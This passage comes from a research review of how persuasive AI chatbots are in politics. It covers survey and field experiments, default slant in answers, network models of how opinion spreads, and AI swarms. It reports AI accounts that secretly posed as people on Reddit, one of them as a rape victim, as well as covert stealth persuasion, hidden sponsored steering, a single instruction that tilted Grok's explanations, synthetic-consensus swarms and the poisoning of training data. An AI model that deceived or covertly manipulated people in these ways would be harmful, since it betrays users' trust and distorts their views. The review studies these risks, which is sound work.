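These estimates assume that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect outside the survey, while the video keeps 1%. Chen and colleagues had reason to discount the video heavily, since field experiments on campaigning often find very small effects. But if just over 2% of the video's effect carried over, adverts would cost as little per persuaded voter as the cheapest chatbot conversations. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would raise their cost to roughly $340–530.

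The chatbot's effect is probably smaller outside a survey. Of the 102 people who started a conversation through the paid Meta advert, only 73 wrote a second message. Participants in the original experiment wrote a median of four messages. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific engaged more than people recruited through Meta. The $48–74 range is therefore probably too low, but it's unclear by how much.

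Chen and colleagues' warning about scale depends on similar assumptions. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advert on Meta, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If that rate held among 130 million Americans, the chatbot would gain about 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube campaign. The researchers call this a possible upper bound, partly because people may respond better to a university's adverts than to a campaign's.

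Newer models affect how persuasive a conversation is more than how many people start one. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, on the tuition issue, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the estimated cost would fall by a third, to about $32–49. A better model could also hold people's attention for longer during a conversation, but it wouldn't make them more likely to click on the advert.

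### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He writes that AI has made good arguments very easy to produce, but that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He thinks these limits apply to good uses as well as bad ones. A debunking chatbot, for example, can only reach people who want to discuss their conspiracy theories with it.

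In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiments give AI advantages that a canvasser at someone's door lacks. Participants volunteer their attention, and Tadepalli thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. They also read long paragraphs from a source they trust by default.

The available response rates support the claim about attention:

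- About 0.9% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid Meta advert wrote at least two messages.
- CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes an AI canvassing effort in which more than 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over 1%.
- Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to an AI's texts, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

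An hour is much longer than a nine-minute experiment, so those few voters may have moved a lot. But suppose 1% of a population has a conversation that moves them by 9.4 points, the average in the British policy experiments, and 40% of the change remains after a month. The average effect on the whole population at that point would be about 0.04 points. To have a larger effect, a campaign would need to get far more people to respond or target a small group whose votes matter unusually much.

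*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts performed at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The exchanges were real, and the AI sometimes lied about who it was, for example by posing as a victim of rape. But everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, so the experiment shows what an AI can do once someone wants to listen, and it supports the view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

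Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between a median person's and a median professional's. He defines persuasion broadly to include attracting attention and building relationships, and gives more weight to his impression of AI's real-world effects than to experiments.

### What the missing effects show

Tadepalli asks why we can't see AI persuasion working if AI is so persuasive. His main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective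 Republican persuasion should have produced a late swing towards Republicans.

However, the adverts are weak evidence about chatbots. A campaign can use AI to make a cheap video of a politician in a Trojan horse, but the video can't answer a voter's objections. Experts told KPBS that the adverts were often absurd. The adverts' failure suggests that AI-made videos don't automatically win elections, but the experiments on conversations never implied that they would.

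Election results also can't isolate a small effect. If the adverts had gained Republicans half a point while anger about other things lost them five, the adverts would seem to have failed. But the results are evidence against very large effects. If AI adverts had moved most voters by several points, it would be surprising to see no sign of it in the races with the most spending.

The evidence on foreign influence operations bears more directly on reach. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* similarly reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from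 their own circles in 2026.

These are only the operations that someone caught. One that reaches many real people while looking like the work of ordinary users may be harder to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, warns that some attempts may come to light only much later, or never.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform people already use. Its owner wouldn't need to get anyone's attention, so the failures of campaign adverts and fake accounts are weak evidence about this case.

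### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the cost simulation and the Miami canvassing study, tested this second route. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of three arms:

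- The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view the participant had held at the start, without revealing that it was doing so.
- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
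|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

If attitudes had an SD of 25 on a 0–100 scale, the stealth shift would be about 0.9 points and the overt shift about 9 points, close to the 9.4 points in the British experiments. The large overt shift makes the small stealth shift more informative, because neither stubborn participants nor a policy on which nobody changes their mind can explain the difference.

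The overt effect is about ten times as large in standard deviations and about twenty times as large in percentage points. The second ratio is rough because the smaller effect is rounded to 1 percentage point. The two measures also differ because the percentage-point effect depends on how many people began close enough to the middle to change sides.

The overt conversation has one advantage in this comparison. It came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of arguments that stealth users met in the first week. If the overt effect fell to 40% of its initial size in a month, roughly as in the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be 0.14 SD, still about four times the stealth effect.

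Correcting for fading in the stealth group also makes the comparison fairer. If participants encountered the stealth arguments at an even rate over 56 days, and each effect had a half-life of 24 days, about half of the total effect would remain at the end. Without fading, the stealth effect would then be about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation, so timing can explain some of the difference but not most of it.

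The small stealth estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a simple comparison of the stealth and control groups would have a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for starting attitudes would narrow this to about −0.02 to 0.09, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between first and last answers. These are rough calculations, not Kalla's own intervals, but they suggest that the true stealth effect could be zero or two to three times the estimate. Even the top of the wider interval is only a third of the overt effect.

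### Rare exposure or weak arguments?

The stealth effect could be small because the policy rarely came up or because the chatbot's arguments did little when it did. An average over the whole group can't distinguish these explanations. Each row of the table would produce the same 0.034 SD, ignoring fading:

| Hypothetical exposure over eight weeks | Effect each exposure would need to have |
|---|---|
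| One participant in ten raises the policy, once | 0.34 SD |
| Every participant raises it once | 0.034 SD |
| Every participant raises it once a week | 0.004 SD |

In the first row, a stealth argument is almost as effective as an overt conversation, but 90% of participants never encounter one. In the last row, every participant encounters eight arguments that have almost no effect.

Both rows describe a failed campaign, so the distinction may not matter to someone who wants to change public opinion about this policy. But the rows have different implications for other campaigns. If this one failed because of low exposure, a topic that people discuss every day could produce a much larger effect, whereas if it failed because its arguments were weak, even a popular topic would need a long time.

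Each stealth argument is probably weaker than an overt conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a news story about tariffs may get two slanted sentences, while a participant in an overt conversation gets many claims and answers to their objections. In the contest with human experts, limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies cut its effect by 4.2 points.

Secrecy, by contrast, should make an argument more effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British participants in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's warning had a similar effect. A stealth chatbot avoids this reduction as long as users don't notice the slant. The small effect is therefore unlikely to be due to secrecy. It is more likely due to how seldom the topic came up and how little room the chatbot had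 to argue when it did.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the participants in each group who raised the policy. The stealth chatbot and the unmodified one should behave the same way until a participant first raises it, so these participants should be comparable across the two groups. The difference in their later attitudes would show how effective the arguments were among people who encountered them.

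### How often people bring up politics

Survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is worded, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The 8% figure comes from the Pew Research Center. People must ask AI about any single policy less often than about elections in general.

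The lower figure is consistent with rare exposure. If 8% of participants in the field experiment had raised the economic policy, and each had changed their views as much as in an overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.029 SD, close to what Kalla found. The match may be a coincidence, because participants in a chatbot experiment probably use chatbots more than the average adult, and the share who raised the policy may have been above or below 8%.

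People who do discuss elections with chatbots often want more than facts. Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who used a chatbot at least weekly, according to *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic-language report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In the weeks before the midterms, 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. When users didn't share their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

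Taking part in an election study may itself have prompted these questions, so the 36% doesn't describe the general public. It still complicates Kalla's conclusion that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force users into overt persuasion. They can't, but some users ask for advice. A voter who explains their priorities and asks whom to support is giving the chatbot attention that campaigns struggle to buy.

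A recommendation isn't necessarily persuasion, because the chatbot may help voters choose candidates who share the views they already hold. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased, so their results show that chatbots have an opportunity to influence voters, but not what effect they have.

A chatbot could also bring up politics unprompted, which Kalla's stealth version did not do. That would expose users to more persuasion, but those who wanted a recipe might be annoyed to get an opinion on taxes, and they might notice the pattern or switch to another chatbot. The field experiment estimates neither the gain nor the loss.

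### Longer periods, other topics and trusted companions

Eight weeks is much longer than nine minutes, but people might use the same assistant for years. The effect over longer periods depends on how quickly the influence of each argument fades. If participants kept meeting stealth arguments at the same rate and each effect had a half-life of 24 days, the total effect would have reached about 80% of its final level by the end of the eight weeks. It would level off at around 0.04 SD, or 1 point on a scale with an SD of 25. If nothing faded, it would reach about 0.22 SD, or 5.5 points, after a year.

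The second figure is less plausible, given how quickly political opinions returned to their earlier levels in most follow-ups. But the field experiment can't rule it out, because a single measurement at the end of eight weeks can't show whether the effect was still growing.

The topic matters too. Many people already have an opinion about economic policy before they discuss it with a chatbot, and they also hear about the subject from other sources. Someone who asks about an obscure ballot measure or an unfamiliar medical treatment may have no prior opinion. Such topics come up rarely for any one person, but the chatbot's answer could be most of what that person ever reads about them.

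The stealth chatbot always argued against what participants already believed. That is a natural way to test persuasion, but an operator could also reinforce existing views or urge supporters to act. In the petition experiments, the AI got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. We therefore can't infer from Kalla's result on attitudes what eight weeks of encouragement would do to turnout or donations.

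Participants may also have trusted a custom-built chatbot less than a companion they had known for years. Chen and colleagues (2025) expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and form one-sided emotional attachments to them. People grew attached to a warm AI in the month-long trial, but the trial did not test whether attached users change their political opinions more easily.

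### Slanted answers, suggestions and advertisements

A chatbot can influence people even if nobody instructs it to argue. Default bias is a slant in its ordinary answers or suggestions that no user asked for. Three experiments suggest that people respond to such slants, or fail to notice them:

- In a study in *PNAS Nexus*, 1,912 people read summaries of historical events, and slants in the AI-written ones influenced their opinions.
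- In experiments published in *Science Advances*, about 2,500 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested slanted text. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and warnings about the bias did not prevent this.
- In an experiment with 179 people, a chatbot worked undisclosed advertisements into its answers, and participants had trouble spotting them.

Warnings failed in the writing experiments, but in Orchinik and Rand's study a warning roughly halved the effect of an AI's arguments. One possible reason is that people can be on guard against an argument, but a suggested phrase becomes part of their own text. The studies also used different warnings and topics, so this explanation is tentative.

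Chatbots can have a large commercial influence on people who come to them for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a catalogue of e-books and chose one to receive. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books without restrictions, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, well above the share who did when these books were merely placed in the search results or the chat. Persuasion still led more participants to choose sponsored books than placement did when the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored".

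Participants could give up their book for $1. The researchers detected no difference between conditions in how many kept it, so people steered by the chatbot did not seem to value their choice less. The steering is therefore hard to classify as a harm to the individual reader, though it would matter a great deal to a competing publisher.

These results are compatible with Kalla's. Everyone in the history experiment read a summary, everyone in the writing experiments wrote about the topic, and everyone in the bookshop wanted a book. In the field experiment, the chatbot could argue only if the policy came up, and it then had to argue against an existing opinion. Suppose one slanted answer shifts opinion by 0.1 SD, half of the participants see one such answer during the eight weeks, and half of the effect fades by the end. The average shift would then be 0.025 SD, slightly less than Kalla measured.

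Audits of real chatbots measure how much their answers slant in ordinary use. Before the midterms, the CITP researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races send political questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, far less often than in the Yale conversations, where users had explained their views at length.

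The 0.10 SD measures how much the answers varied, not how much anyone's opinion changed, so it can't be compared directly with Kalla's 0.034 SD. The slant is also small, since the researchers equate 0.12 SD with about a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale.

The direction of this persuasion matters more for cumulative influence. If ChatGPT's answers pull Democrats slightly to the left and Republicans slightly to the right, the effects could cancel in the national average while the parties move further apart. A study that reported only average opinion would miss this. Kalla's experiment doesn't test for this divergence either, because its stealth chatbot pushed everyone away from their starting view.

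Defaults can also change quickly. About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, CITP Blog, 2026). ChatGPT now named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. The share of its answers to requests for voting advice that cited the official voting-information source OpenAI had built into ChatGPT fell from 78% before the election to zero. Some of the change may come from asking about the election in the past tense. The slant towards the user's party was slightly smaller, at 0.08 SD, and no longer statistically significant.

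Default bias could reach more people than a stealth campaign on one policy because it can affect many topics at once. People can also be exposed to it without opening a chatbot. According to CITP Blog, 65% of Americans say they encounter AI-generated summaries in search engines at least sometimes. A person who never asks about tariffs might still read slanted summaries about wages, housing and strikes, which could all shift their general attitude towards government.

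It is still a conjecture that such effects compound over years. The experiments on summaries, writing suggestions and advertisements measured what people believed, chose or noticed only after short exposure. In the one field experiment that tried stealth persuasion for eight weeks, any accumulation on a single policy was too small or too slow to produce a large effect.

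## How influence spreads between people

Someone whose view of a tax changes during a chat with an AI may argue for the new view at dinner and persuade a partner who has never used the chatbot. None of the persuasion experiments described so far measured this kind of spillover. The best estimates come from older field experiments on voting, and mathematical models give some indication of when spillover would matter most.

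### Why individual randomisation misses it

Comparing a treatment group with a control group accurately measures a conversation's effect only if no participant's conversation affects the other participants. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Suppose a chat moves treated participants by 8 points, and each of them then talks to a different control participant, who moves by 2 points in the same direction. The groups now differ by 6 points, which underestimates the chat's 8-point effect on treated participants and leaves out its 2-point effect on the control group. If treated participants instead irritated control participants into moving 2 points in the opposite direction, the groups would differ by 10 points, which overestimates the effect on treated participants.

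Online experiments mostly avoid this problem, because a few thousand strangers recruited through Prolific rarely know each other. But this also means that the people who might hear the AI's arguments from participants are outside the study. The measured effect is right for the participants but doesn't include any effect on those other people.

### What a network does to a one-off shift

Researchers use models of opinion in networks to work out what spillover could add. In a well-known model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, each person has a fixed starting view and repeatedly mixes it with the current views of their neighbours, meaning anyone whose opinion they take into account:

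**new view = s × starting view + n × average view of neighbours, where s + n = 1**

*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of such models, describes the starting view as private and the mixture as the opinion a person expresses. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) says the starting view represents whatever shaped the person before the discussion began. Experiments have validated the model in small and medium-sized groups, which are much smaller than a country's population.

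*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states as a lemma that opinions settle if everyone keeps some attachment to their starting view and influence can travel from anyone to anyone, and that each final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting views. People who only talk among themselves therefore never move beyond the range of views they began with.

As an example, ten colleagues have s and n both at 0.5, and each listens equally to the whole group, themselves included. An AI shifts one colleague's starting view up by 10 points, which raises the group's average by 1 point. After enough discussion, that colleague is 5.5 points above their old position and the other nine are each 0.5 points above theirs. The shifts still total 10 points and average 1. Discussion spread the shift without enlarging it, because the nine drew their colleague back by 4.5 points, the same amount as their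 own combined gain.

This makes the retention figures from follow-up surveys harder to interpret. A researcher who surveyed only the persuaded colleague would find that 45% of the effect had disappeared, although the missing 4.5 points had spread to others in the office. Some of the fading in the political follow-ups could be spillover too, but the surveys can't show how much, because forgetting and counter-arguments would produce the same numbers.

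The average stays the same only if everyone has equal influence. Suppose nine colleagues listen only to the tenth, their manager, who listens to the average of the nine. Raising the manager's starting view by 10 points raises the group's average by 3.7 points, while raising one of the others' by the same amount raises it by 0.7. A campaign that can identify the managers can take advantage of this unequal influence, but an AI that persuades people at random gains nothing from it on average.

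### When the AI never leaves

An assistant in daily use keeps exerting influence after the first conversation. Suppose it has a permanent weight of 0.05 in everyone's opinion, neighbours have a weight of 0.5, and the starting view has the remaining 0.45. The assistant's position is 40 points above the average starting view. At the first step, the population's average rises by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. At the second, everyone's neighbours have also moved by 2 points, and half of that adds to the assistant's pull, so the total is 3 points. It then rises to 3.5 and 3.75, and settles at 4:

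**shift in the average = AI's weight × AI's distance ÷ (1 − neighbours' weight) = 0.05 × 40 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points**

Without neighbours, the average would have moved by only 2 points if people had given the spare weight of 0.5 to their starting views. If they had instead split it between their starting views and the assistant in the existing proportions, the assistant would have had a weight of 0.1 and moved them by 4 points on its own. Neighbours therefore amplify the AI's influence only to the extent that people rely on them instead of on their own starting views.

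A randomised trial would miss half of the 4 points. The table assumes that users and non-users mix evenly, and that non-users give their own starting views the 0.05 weight that users give the assistant.

| Share of people who use the assistant | Shift among users | Shift among non-users | Difference a trial would find | Shift in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.2 points | 2 points | 0.4 points |
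| 50% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 2 points | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 3.8 points | 1.8 points | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The trial finds 2 points in every row, because whatever users pass on to each other they also pass on to the control group.

If the model has no fixed starting view, the assistant eventually moves the population the full 40 points. Without the assistant, people in such a model normally reach a consensus that mixes their initial opinions, as *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) explains. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) notes that this changes "dramatically" once some individuals never change their opinion, and an assistant with a fixed position acts as such an individual. If neighbours have a weight of 0.95 and the assistant 0.05, the population closes 5% of the remaining gap at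 each step and covers half the distance after about 14 steps.

The forecast therefore depends on whether people have a starting view to return to. Political opinions drifted back in most of the follow-ups, as did those of the Fox viewers who had watched CNN, so the version of the model with a starting view is more plausible over months. It is less certain over decades, since a teenager who grows up with an assistant may form their starting view partly from its answers. The model also doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so one step could be a day or a year.

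In the experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots also shifted their positions towards those of their users, most often in response to emotion and personal stories. If the assistant in the worked case always met its users halfway, the average would move by about 2 points instead of 4.

### Why a shared slant does not cancel

When many people make independent errors, averaging their judgements cancels most of the errors and keeps what the judgements have in common. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that this is how crowds can be wiser than their members. The same cancellation limits how much ordinary conversation can move public opinion. Suppose a million voters each hear a friend exaggerate about a tax, and the exaggerations shift their views in random directions, typically by 10 points. The average view would typically shift by about 0.01 points (10 ÷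 √1,000,000). If the same voters instead asked one chatbot whose answers shifted everyone by 1 point in the same direction, the average would move by 1 point, a hundred times as much, even though each person's view moved only a tenth as far.

Human persuaders aren't really independent, because they read the same newspapers and belong to the same political parties. AI differs from them in degree. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting errors, points out that AI advice is new in that many people privately consult a single authoritative source that is always available. Someone who hears the same argument from five friends might count it as five independent opinions without knowing that all five asked the same assistant.

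Using models from different companies may not help much if they lean the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original text, and scored the opinion in each text before and after. Google's Gemma 3 made the posts it improved more favourable to every topic except atheism, and less favourable to atheism. Models from different families had largely similar slants, possibly because developers train them on overlapping internet data.

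Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people used such a model to edit their posts on a social network. They used a variant of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which the AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" to everyone. They show that, when everyone is equally influential and equally stubborn, the network enlarges the slant if people give more weight to their neighbours' real opinions than to their own starting views. The worked case above just meets this condition, with a weight of 0.5 on neighbours' real opinions and 0.45 on starting views. By their measure, however, the amplification there is only 1.1-fold, because they compare the final shift with the slant in the edited posts, which would be 3.6 points, rather than with the 2 points by which those posts first move a reader.

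The largest amplification across the many settings simulated was 8.9-fold, on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. In those runs, the AI edited every post by 60% of users for 100 steps. The slants and the network came from real data, but the users were simulated, so no real person's opinion changed. A ratio can also be large simply because the original slant was small.

A platform's owner can also choose the direction of influence. In the same paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context to posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post, compared with a majority of its claims about the pro-life posts. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one of X's four guidelines, which told Grok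 to challenge mainstream narratives. A single instruction can therefore tilt the explanations read by everyone who uses the feature. The audit covered only one topic and did not test whether readers changed their minds.

### Rival systems and social correction

Rival assistants can cancel each other out, just as opposing campaigns' chatbots can. Suppose a rival assistant in the worked case has a weight of 0.03 and a position 40 points below the average, and the starting view's weight falls to 0.42 to make room for it. The average then moves by 1.6 points instead of 4. If the two assistants had equal weights, the average would not move.

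Opposing shifts that cancel out across a population can also hide a growing division. ChatGPT's slant towards each user's party might have this effect. If each half of the population uses only the assistant that leans its way and talks only to its own side, one half moves up by 4 points and the other moves down by 4, so they end up 8 points further apart.

Social correction works best when few people use the AI. In the first row of the table above, each user's non-using friends keep them close to their old opinion, and the population moves by only 0.4 points. As more people adopt the AI, each user has fewer non-using friends to disagree with it.

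An AI in a group could also reduce division or introduce new ideas. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than networks of only humans or only AIs, though the researchers call these findings preliminary. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a chatbot joined ten-minute discussions, mostly among five people, and raised arguments the group had not considered. Less polarisation isn't always a benefit, since a single slanted model could also reduce it by moving a population towards one position.

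### Spillovers in voting experiments

Married couples tend to vote alike, but not necessarily because they influence each other. They may have married because they already agreed, and they live in the same neighbourhood and see the same campaign material. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) separated influence from similarity with an experiment on households with two registered voters. Canvassers urged whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. Because someone had opened the door in both groups, Nickerson could compare the other voter in each household across the two groups.

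Nickerson's experiment took place before the September 2002 primary elections in Denver and Minneapolis, according to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science research. According to the notes, turnout rose by 9.8 percentage points among people who heard the canvasser's appeal and by 6.0 points among the people they lived with. Nickerson concludes that 60% of the propensity to vote passed to the other member of the household. Some of those people may have overheard the canvasser, in which case part of the 60% came from direct exposure.

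Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, looked for the same effect among friends. On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

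The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the reminder without pictures had no measurable effect. To measure the spillover, Bond and colleagues compared friends of people who had seen the pictures with friends of people in the control group. For each close friend who saw the pictures, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, and the average user had about ten close friends. The researchers estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting, although they made up 93% of all friendships.

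These totals are uncertain. The standard error of the direct effect implies a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, and the effect per close friend was only slightly larger than the 0.17 points that chance could plausibly produce. The influence also can't keep spreading at the measured rate. The effect on each close friend was 57% as large as the direct effect, so if every increase spread to ten more people at that rate, the total increase would grow almost sixfold at each step until everybody voted. Either the estimate is too high or the influence dies out quickly, for instance because it depended on seeing a friend's picture that day.

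The evidence that spillover exists is stronger than the evidence about its size. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, and turnout rose again among both the people who saw the message and their close friends. The paper reports that the total effect on friends was again probably larger than the direct effect. *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, by Dahlgaard and colleagues, reviews the research and cites a field experiment from 2012 that mailed reminders to voters and found spillover within households but none between them.

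All of these experiments measured turnout, which may spread more easily than opinions. Someone who decides to vote can offer another person a lift to the polling station, and few people object to voting in principle, but someone who comes home with a new view of immigration may start an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relation between an AI's effect on opinions and its effect on petition signing, so Nickerson's 60% may not apply to opinions. Influence on voting travelled through close relationships, so a person's thousand online contacts may matter less than the people they live with.

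### Experiments with AI in groups

Recent experiments place an AI in a group of people or have one person interact with several AIs. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, recruited 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether a political statement was true, read three responses and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a chatbot that had the correct answer and tailored its message to the reader.

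Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 steps in the treatment group and 0.1 in the control group. (A table in the paper swaps these figures, which seems to be a labelling error.) The chatbot therefore remained persuasive when it competed with human voices, even though it sent one message and couldn't reply to objections.

Participants also chose three accounts to follow, and 70% of the treatment group followed the chatbot at least once. If an AI could change whom people listen to as well as what they think, that would be an important form of spillover. Proma and colleagues report that the treatment group followed more accurate people, with an average error of 1.55 steps compared with 2.02 in the control group, but this comparison is biased against the control group. To exclude the chatbot, the researchers dropped the most accurate account each participant followed. This removed the chatbot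 for participants who followed it, but removed the most accurate human for control participants. Suppose the people available have errors of 1, 2 and 3 steps. After the exclusion, a control participant who follows all three has an average error of 2.5, while a treated participant who follows the chatbot and two of the three people at random has an expected average of 2. That gap is about as large as the reported one, so the chatbot may not have changed which people participants chose.

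Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how many AIs it takes to change a group's habits. Over 40 rounds, random pairs of participants described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. With no AI, people's descriptions gradually became more alike. When 12.5% of the group were AIs, agreement was 8% stronger and still centred on human descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit. When a third were AIs, agreement was 23% weaker. When three quarters were AIs, agreement was strong again, but people had adopted the AIs' way of describing the shape in terms of triangles and squares.

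The AIs' descriptions were already similar to each other before the first round, and they changed less than the humans' did. This is an example of AIs pushing a real group of people in a shared direction. When a third of participants were AIs, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. However, the condition with 12.5% AIs included only three AIs, which suggests a single group of 24. One unusual group could therefore produce a difference between conditions. People also have little reason to defend their description of a shape, whereas many would defend their view on abortion.

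In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a participant and an AI listened to the same persuasive AI. Participants changed their attitudes more when the listening AI accepted the argument, and their acceptance rose notably at the moment the AI did so. An operator who controls several accounts could therefore use one to make an argument and others to appear to accept it.

### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that someone could do this with thousands of accounts. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tend to repeat the same text, which makes them easier to detect.

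Their main concern about opinion is synthetic consensus, in which a swarm could make a fringe view look like the majority's in many communities at once. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. Readers would count the accounts as separate opinions, though all of them had a single source, and might repeat the message to their friends.

The worked case gives a rough idea of the scale required. Suppose neighbours' opinions have a weight of 0.5, and a swarm with a position 40 points away makes up a tenth of the voices each person listens to. The average opinion would move by about 3.6 points, but by only 0.04 points if the swarm made up one voice in a thousand. To succeed, the swarm would have to get people to listen to its accounts, a problem campaigns also have with chatbots.

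Schroeder and colleagues present their pathways to harm as "conditional claims", which they argue for but don't test in an experiment. The main field evidence they cite on opinions comes from a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. AI would make posts cheaper, but that wouldn't by itself bring a message to the other 99% of users.

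They also doubt that helpful swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms tend to reward outrage and honest operators can't impersonate or deceive people. These are plausible reasons to expect an imbalance, but nobody has measured it.

A swarm might also reach people through the assistants they already use. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data for AI models. If this works, one operator could slant the answers of several companies' chatbots at once, and competition between those companies would offer little protection.

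Simulations can explore such scenarios but can't confirm them. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a language model plays both the biased agents and the people they try to influence, so the validity of the results depends on whether the model responds to persuasion as people do. Field evidence is scarce partly because realistic tests are hard to run ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the AI comments from what appears to be the secret Reddit experiment, which drew objections because it used invented identities and profiled people without their consent. The paper covers the accounts' tactics but not whether the readers influenced anyone else.

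### Do people pass on what an AI persuaded them of?

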